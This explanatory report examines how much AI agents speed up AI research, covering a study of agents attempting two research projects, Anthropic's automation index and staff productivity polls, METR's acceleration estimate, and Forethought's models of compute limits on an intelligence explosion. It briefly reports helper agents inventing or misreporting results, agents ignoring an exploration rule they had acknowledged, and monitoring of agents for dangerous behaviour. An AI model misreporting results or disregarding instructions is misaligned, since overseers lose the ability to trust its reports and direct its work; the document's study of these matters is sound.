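| Reading | Literature reviews that impressed the authors | The final papers cited 16 and 36 works; the originals cited 52 and 69 |
| Ideation and planning | First hypotheses much like the authors' own | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5; the other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours |
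| Coding and debugging | All the engineering, including repairs to four rented machines that kept crashing | In one run, the agent saved an access token in its code repository |
| Running and monitoring | Hundreds of experiments | More than half of each $3,000 budget went unspent |
| Analysis | One agent caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding | Broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
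| Coordination (writing up) | Complete papers with code to reproduce every result | Dense prose, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

The projects failed at analysis and planning. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis and tested it on too little data. When the result was negative, the agent moved to a less ambitious hypothesis and tested it the same way, so it always ended up with the weakest idea on its list. The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion a "huge leap".

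A researcher might have recovered by designing a stronger test or starting again. The agents had good reason to do so, since their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its comments included many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious, but these were mixed in with dozens of minor complaints. The agents responded to all of them in the same way, adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which left the paper honest but uninteresting.

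Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of judgment and creativity. Some of their coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or got locked into an early conclusion. The cause affects how soon the problem might go away, because better instructions might fix lock-in. The first attempt didn't work. After agents in trial runs committed too early, the team told new agents to spend a minimum time exploring, but the new agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it.

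Neither limited resources nor the scaffold fault explains the agents' poor results well. The original authors had months and much more computing power, but the agents left time and money unused. The fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, but both papers were bad. The team also repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no novel contribution either.

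The study covers only two questions. The graders had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. Some of these weaknesses could have lowered the scores, but probably not from an acceptance to a 1 or a 2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the result describes the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

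### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, a month after that study appeared, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

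The announcement is consistent with the papers' rejection, because an intern under this definition receives a well-defined task, whereas the agents in the study had to work out for themselves what would answer the question. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to what the agents attempted.

OpenAI's evidence comes from its researchers' requests to coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention.

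This figure shows that most of these successes were partial automation. It doesn't measure how much agents speed up researchers, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of explanation. It covers tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition extends to tasks of several days, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

### Whether engineering was automated before judgment

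Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over engineering well before it could choose research directions and interpret results. The two rejected papers are the clearest support for this, because within a single project the same agents succeeded at the engineering but failed at choosing directions and interpreting results. Even colleagues who study AI agents underestimated the engineering. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. Much the same team had earlier found that a similar agent could build and release an iPhone app by itself. Anthropic, which has an incentive to present Claude favourably, also reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

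The order of events fits this pattern less well, though. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues' system was already better than experts at comparing ideas, while Anthropic's best result on the training-code test was a threefold speedup, which a person could beat in a day. The agents in the supervision experiment designed better experiments than two human researchers. GPT-6 still can't fix some bugs, although Owen rated debugging as easier to automate.

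AI does well where someone can check the result quickly or where many past cases show the right answer, and this includes some decisions that people would call judgment. It does badly at deciding whether the evidence is good enough and what to do when an approach fails. Ease of checking, which Owen's interviewees gave as one reason debugging would be automated early, fits these results better than the distinction between engineering and judgment.

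The published tests may also exaggerate AI's progress. Tests are easiest to build for work that can be scored clearly, and companies can train their models on the same kind of work. AI agents will therefore succeed at a larger share of the tasks in published tests than of the tasks in a researcher's week.

### Why a task can be harder inside a project

In a test, someone has already done part of the work by deciding that the task is worth doing, gathering the files and defining success. An agent that can speed up any training script on request may be of little use to a researcher whose script trains the wrong model.

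Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets 97.4% of its tasks right, like the second-best agents on CORE-Bench, would complete 20 such tasks in a row without a mistake only 59% of the time, assuming mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. In the two projects, helper agents invented or misreported results at least five times, but the main agent caught the problem each time. A poor choice of dataset is much harder to catch than a statistical error, because it makes every later result less useful without causing anything to fail.

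On long projects, agents can also lose track of their instructions, a problem that an hour-long test would probably miss. An agent can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so its scaffold periodically summarizes what has happened. Kirgis and colleagues think this is partly why their agents lost track of instructions about exploration, reviews and page limits that they had understood on the first day.

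The parts of a project also have to influence one another. The AI reviewers in the two projects found many of the same faults as the human experts, so they would have done fairly well on a separate test of spotting weaknesses. Both papers were bad, so it is unknown whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Their reviews still didn't improve the research, because the agent that received them couldn't tell which criticism should have ended the project.

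A person could have pointed out on the first day that the datasets were too small, and the agents had the time and money to act on it. Saying so would have taken a minute, but seeing the problem would have taken much longer, because the person would have had to read the results and know the field well. Nobody has yet repeated the two projects with a researcher checking in once a day.

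## Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Researchers at AI companies do check on their agents. Anthropic has published three kinds of figures on research done this way, and they seem to conflict. By the company's own measurement, Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026. In a March poll of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. In August, the company's public position was that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

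Figures for a share of work, a researcher speedup and a pace of progress can differ widely and all be true. But some combinations are arithmetically impossible, and the fourfold gain is the hardest of the three figures to reconcile with the other two.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. To build the index, Anthropic examined records of its own work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, and had its models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to keep publishing the figures.

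In February 2026, under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4, the level at which AI leads and a person supervises. By August, 26% was. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% at AL4. None had reached AL5, so roughly 64% was at AL3. The chart starts in August 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so it doesn't cover the period before Anthropic's staff had coding agents.

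News reports give the 26% only as a share of "work", which could mean hours, tasks or items in the records. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. If those 26 take one hour each and the other 74 take five, Claude leads less than 7% of the hours. If those 26 take five hours each and the other 74 take one, it leads 64%.

Internal records also capture some kinds of work more fully than others. An agent's task usually starts with a written request and ends with a written result, while a researcher who spends an afternoon working out why an experiment failed may leave one line on Slack. This would make AI's share look too large. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate work that AI did. If the same model overrated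 every month's work to the same degree, the upward trend would be more reliable than the estimated share itself.

Even a real rise from under 1% to 26% could mean only a modest change in researchers' work, because the index counts work that passes a threshold. The next table treats the shares as fractions of the hours the work would take without AI. It uses the same two guesses as the Epoch AI section about how much human time is still needed at AL3 and AL4, and assumes that lower levels save no time.

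| Level in August | Share of work | Human time left, optimistic | Human time left, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL4 | 26% | 25% | 40% |
| AL3 | 64% | 60% | 70% |
| AL2 or below | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| All work | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| Researcher speedup | | 1.8× | 1.5× |

If the 26% had still been at AL3, with everything else the same, the speedups would have been 1.6 and 1.4. The widely reported jump from AL3 would therefore have made researchers about 12–17% faster.

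The key unknown is therefore how much time people spend supervising agents, which Anthropic's figures on oversight don't measure. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked all their actions, and only about 50 high-priority transcripts a week went to people. Reviewing those takes hardly any human time, but the monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, and somebody still has to judge whether an agent's experiment was any good.

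### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported increasing gains. In the August 2025 survey mentioned earlier, they used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, the study surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, 53 of whom also seem to have been interviewed, and used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two percentages are reasonably consistent. If the 60% is a share of the hours the work would have taken without AI, Claude must have made that part 2.25 times as fast to produce an overall speedup of 1.5.

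Early in 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. This wide range suggests that they understood the question differently or had very different jobs.

That survey was mainly meant to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, and its design may have pushed answers towards caution. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the design in detail. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from nearly impossible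 to almost as likely as not.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed little risk, mostly because of other evidence.

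In the larger March 2026 poll, which had a different purpose, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was about four times as much.

The question covers only projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which is meant to exclude extra work that people take on only because it takes so little effort with AI. Read literally, it is about the speedup on the old mix of tasks, which is the conservative figure. But respondents have to imagine a way of working that many of them have left behind. One Anthropic employee said in an internal discussion that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. Someone in that position has to guess how long the project would have taken by hand.

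Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Employees of a company that sells the model also have an obvious reason to think well of it. Still, Anthropic finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

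Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a much lower figure a month earlier. In a February podcast interview, he estimated the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. He may have meant the speed of the whole company, and Mythos Preview was a better model than those he could have been describing. Even so, a better model alone can hardly explain the gap between 1.2x and 4x.

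The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

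### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code that never gets merged. The company thinks the 80% figure is conservative, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automated tools.

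Code output per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Put together, the two figures show how little the share of code tells us about hours saved. Call an engineer's daily output in 2024 one unit. It is now eight units, of which Claude writes at least 6.4. Claude can have replaced at most the one unit that people used to write, so at least 5.4 of its 6.4 units are additional code. (This mixes a company-wide share with a typical engineer's output, so it is only approximate.)

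The value of the additional code is disputed. Kwa applies several standard economic models to the eightfold increase. If a line of code is as good as it used to be, all of them imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total effective output. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader questioned this because the 90% was supposed to cover only code that people commit to the relevant repositories, which should exclude some of the low-value code.

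The filter helps with quality but not with importance. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, which supports Kwa's assumption as far as quality goes. But good code can still do something nobody much needed. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but before AI the company evidently hadn't thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so they can't count as four years of progress.

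### How fast the models improve

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up progress range from about 1.5 times to just under 2 times. According to Brinsa, the private version of the company's August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Later estimates appeared in system cards, which describe the testing of new models. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was at least 1.5 in September's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

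An outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and they conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

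METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

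The result depends quite a lot on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for Anthropic's higher figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look like an acceleration. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, the kind AI seems to improve at fastest.

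METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its very uncertain guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic's claim that AI hadn't yet doubled its progress could therefore still be true in October, when the total pace had doubled. If the pace had tripled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 2.6, and the claim would be false.

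Anthropic treats a doubling as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated R&D, so small differences around a factor of two matter. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the report understated the overall acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

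Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he says many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

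### Whether the figures can all be true

The next table applies Amdahl's law as a quick test. The calculation again treats the index's shares as fractions of the hours the work would take without AI, and assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work.

| What AI does to the work | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|
| The 26% at AL4 takes no time | 1.35× |
| The 90% at AL3 or above goes twice as fast | 1.8× |
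| The 90% goes six times as fast | 4× |
| The 90% takes no time | 10× |

The index is easy to reconcile with researchers at the company working less than twice as fast as they would without AI, but much harder to reconcile with the March poll. A fourfold gain would require the 90% to go six times as fast, leaving ten minutes of human time for every hour the work used to take. In those ten minutes, the researcher would have to explain the task, then read and correct Claude's output. Most of this work is at AL3, where people direct the AI closely. Claude also led less of the work in March than in August.

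If Anthropic's shares describe how people spend their hours now, the average from the first section applies, and the 90% has to go only 4.3 times as fast. Even so, each hour of that work would have to be done in about 14 minutes.

If the table's assumptions hold, October's twelvefold gain exceeds the limit, because the untouched 10% alone would take more than a twelfth of the old hours. The gain could be right only if AI had taken over more of the work since August or also sped up the rest, or if the index's shares aren't shares of the old hours.

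The estimates appear to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Staff compare their speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic's progress with its progress in 2024 and 2025, when staff already used AI. Someone who was 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it in August 2025, and four times as fast in March 2026, sped up by a factor of about 2.7 between those dates.

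The rest probably comes from how people judge their own speed. A reader of Redwood Research's analysis of the poll suggested that people with a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their days, which the model has just made fast, and haven't yet noticed the tasks that have replaced them. The researcher in the invented working week would notice coding become ten times faster, although the week's work as a whole went only 1.7 times as fast. People also tend to give Claude the tasks it does well, so their everyday impression of its speed comes from its best work.

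Extra work of low value can inflate the estimates too, despite the poll's careful wording. Anthropic describes a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than it can pursue. A researcher who builds five tools when one would have been enough has, in some sense, produced five times as much. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly calls the share of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

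Even accurate estimates of each person's speedup wouldn't give the team's speedup. Suppose four people do equal parts of a project one after another, and AI makes three of them four times as fast and the fourth no faster. The median speedup is four, but the project goes only 2.3 times as fast. Another reader replied that a company would move people and money to whatever was slowing the work. That is true up to a point, but retraining or hiring people takes time. Human code review has become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

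### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter meaning for the fourfold claim. AI has given Anthropic a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if the company would be just as happy with staff who have no AI but do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings, without tiring. Someone who would need four times as long to do today's tasks by hand could easily fall short of this standard, because without AI they would do different tasks. Having four times as many employees would also help less than having employees who are four times as fast, since some work can't be divided.

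By this standard, Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. It believed that well-informed employees who had thought about the question also put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true figure had been 4, Redwood would have expected AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

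Some readers thought the objection was obvious because surveys are unreliable. Others pointed out that Anthropic had visibly sped up its product releases, and one doubted that any evidence it could publish would satisfy its critics. An earlier system card had met the same reaction. In *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan noted that heavy users of Claude had reported a median speedup of two times and a mean above three, and suspected that the numbers were inflated.

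Redwood Research also estimated that a fourfold speedup of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fivefold speedup. By its reading, the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, requires about an eightfold speedup for the same doubling. Anthropic had written that doubling its progress would need an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, which would mean about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold.

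METR's assessment allows a rough check of these conversions, and it is some evidence against the sceptics. If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, Redwood Research's own conversion implies that AI makes Anthropic's staff a little more than four times as fast. Either AI's help more than doubled in the six months after April, the guess of 1.55 was too low, progress responds more strongly to labour than Redwood Research assumed, or the benchmarks exaggerate the progress. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which would require a labour speedup of less than two.

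According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's conversion has held up worst. It required a factor of 40 for the pace of progress to double. Anthropic's staff now claim a factor of 12, and the pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI if METR is right. The requirement was therefore several times too strict, and it was even further off if 12 is too high, as it probably is.

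## Interviews about fully automated research labour and the wait for experiments

Redwood Research estimated that making Anthropic's staff four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. A large part of that gap comes from experiments, which take computing power and time no matter how quickly people or AI systems work. To find out how much experiments would hold back progress, Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked researchers to imagine a company with almost unlimited labour.

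### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company. The copies would have the same skills as that employee but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much labour. The company would also have enough computing power to run the copies without taking any from research, and the computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

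Each interviewee chose one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster the copies would have finished it. They then estimated how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress.

| Interviewee | Speedup of own project | Overall progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5×; 2–2.5×; 3× |
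| 2 | 2–10× | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10×; 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3×; 5–10× |

Forethought summarises these estimates as progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though the first interviewee's figure for the next three years is only 1.5. Even the highest estimate is far below 900. Most interviewees thought the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

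The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time. The first and fifth expected it to be larger over longer periods, and the fourth expected it to shrink. One interviewee thought the copies would soon use up the easy improvements and then get diminishing returns without more computing power. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

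All these figures are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and the interviewees stressed how uncertain they were. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One interviewee also doubted the scenario itself, because real AI systems would probably be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

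### Why waiting differs from working

Owen's interviewees described monitoring training runs as real work, but most of an experiment is machine time. Training a model for two weeks costs money but may need only a few hours of anyone's attention, and the researcher works on something else the rest of the time.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for labour and 40 for waiting on experiments. If the labour took no time, the project would take 40 days, a speedup of 2.5. Copies that think 30 times as fast would get close to this limit without any extra workers, because they would do the labour in two days and finish the project in 42. Any large further gain has to come from shorter waits. If the labour took no time and the waiting were halved, the project would take 20 days, a speedup of 5. If people still did all the labour at their old speed, halving the waiting would give a speedup of only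 1.25.

These figures apply to a single project. If all the projects at a company went 2.5 times as fast, researchers would submit experiments 2.5 times as often to the same processors. A company with enough idle processors could run them all, but if the processors were already busy, the queue would grow until the company finished no more projects a month than before. At such a company, halving the computing power each project needs would double the number of projects finished a month, however fast the labour was.

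Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments, including training that didn't directly contribute to a released model.

The final runs also cause long waits, as they can take three months or more according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A company can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody knows how much either approach can help.

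### How labour could save computing power

Forethought asked the interviewees how much the copies would gain from four ways of using experiments better. The numbers in the first three rows of the table refer to the experimental part of a project, and those in the last row refer to the whole project.

| Improvement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3× | 1.5–2× | 2–5× | 2–5× | 1.05× |
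| Better design | 1.15× | Less than no bugs | 2–4× | 2–5× | 1.1–1.15× |
| Smaller runs where possible | 1.05× | More than no bugs | 10× | "Massively" faster | 1.15–1.2× |
| Better use of people and processors | 1.2× | About the same as no bugs | 10–100× | Hardly matters | 1.05× |

The disagreement about bugs is partly about what counts as a bug. Coding errors waste little time in large experiments, because researchers usually find them in smaller runs first. These errors are more common in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. One interviewee expected a significant gain from preventing bugs if the term also included experiments that answer a misguided question. Preventing such experiments takes research judgment as well as careful coding.

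Interviewees disagreed just as much about design. One thought many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so the copies might run more of the valuable ones. The copies could also read the entire research literature, which no person can do. Going by the prediction tests described earlier, choosing better between two ideas would save nearly a fifth of the computing power if both needed the same amount to try.

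Copies that watch every run constantly could also stop failing runs early. Suppose that 20 of the 40 days of waiting in the 100-day project are spent on runs that fail, and that the copies could recognise these failures a quarter of the way through. Stopping the runs then would save 15 days. If the labour took no time, the project would take only the remaining 25 days of waiting and go four times as fast.

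One interviewee thought that processors are already used efficiently, especially in large experiments. If so, using people and processors better would help little. Another saw a lot of waste in how companies communicate and in teams that pursue work of doubtful value, but suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies run despite the waste.

Even small savings like the fifth interviewee's are consistent with a threefold speedup. If the first three savings multiply, they make experiments about 1.3 to 1.45 times as fast. With the fourth saving included, and if labour takes no time, progress would be about three times as fast, provided that waiting had originally taken just under half of the elapsed time. The third and fourth interviewees' much larger estimates depend on the copies saving a great deal of computing power.

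Some improvements need few large experiments. Interviewees mentioned better prompts, better scaffolds, and many small specialised versions of a model. They thought progress on these was limited more by talent than by computing power. One suggested having the copies work on hard problems together and training the next model on what they produced. The gains might be large, but they wouldn't extend to every part of model development.

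### Methods that work only at large scale

Researchers already test most ideas on small models first. Writing the code for these experiments often takes longer than running them, so automating the labour would let a company run many more. But some methods help only large models. One interviewee's example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improved OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the method only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

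Some evidence suggests that this problem goes beyond a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for the main phase of training by 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over three years, that compounds to 3.4-fold for small models and 15.6-fold for the largest. Researchers who could train only small models would have missed most of the improvement.

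On the other hand, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and fast, careful AI researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is mixed evidence on whether computing power is a limit. They say it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

### How far labour can replace computing power

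Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which the first section applied to coding and the rest of research. For labour and computing power, it measures how much companies change their mix of the two when their relative price changes. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If companies then use twice as much computing per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If they use four times as much, it is 2. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, the mix stays the same and the elasticity is 0.

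If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research while computing power stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limit with a standard formula:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power and L is labour, both set to 1 today. σ is the elasticity, and α is the weight of computing power in research. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which grows without limit as L grows.

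Forethought sets α to one half. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending. If companies divide their money well, α should also be about two thirds. The table applies the formula to the 900-fold increase in labour from the interviews.

| Elasticity σ | Limit with unlimited labour, α = ½ | 900 times the labour, α = ½ | 900 times the labour, α = ⅔ |
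|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 4.5× | 2.4× |
| 0.8 | 16× | 8× | 3.6× |
| 0.9 | 512× | 16× | 5.8× |
| 1 | None | 30× | 9.7× |

The comparison with the interviews is loose, because thinking faster may be worth more than having more workers and computing power keeps growing in the interview scenario. Still, when α is one half, the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 times for the speedup corresponds to elasticities from 0.5 to more than 0.9. People who agree that experiments will be the main limit can therefore estimate speedups that differ by a factor of ten.

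Epoch AI has argued that labour and computing power may be poor substitutes for each other. It gives the example of US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital has been estimated at 0.7. With that value in the formula, even unlimited labour would make research only about five times as fast (Forethought rounds differently and gets six). Ideas also tend to get harder to find, so the pace would later fall unless researchers could run more experiments.

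Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because companies learn to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers that think very quickly might do this in weeks.

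Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. Over the past ten years, the number of experiments close in size to the largest models that the world could run fell significantly, yet Forethought sees no sign that progress in algorithms slowed. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter, and that they get no easier to run as the largest models grow.

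This is good evidence against a very strict limit, though it doesn't show that small experiments would be enough if computing power stopped growing. Forethought thinks an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 is most likely. With its α, that range allows research to become at least 30 times as fast. Forethought still gives only a 10–40% chance of a full software intelligence explosion, in which AI's effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

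### The slow corporations

A thought experiment about slow corporations considers the effect of removing research labour rather than adding it. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only one week for every 50 that NormalCorp has. It also has a fifth of the staff, none better than NormalCorp's median employee. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less. Supporters of the argument guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its own time to match SlowCorp's progress.

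AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many AI researchers as NormalCorp, all of them world-class and thinking 50 times as fast. The supporters argue that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies progress by ten, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should multiply it by at least roughly ten too. Their best guess is a factor of about 20.

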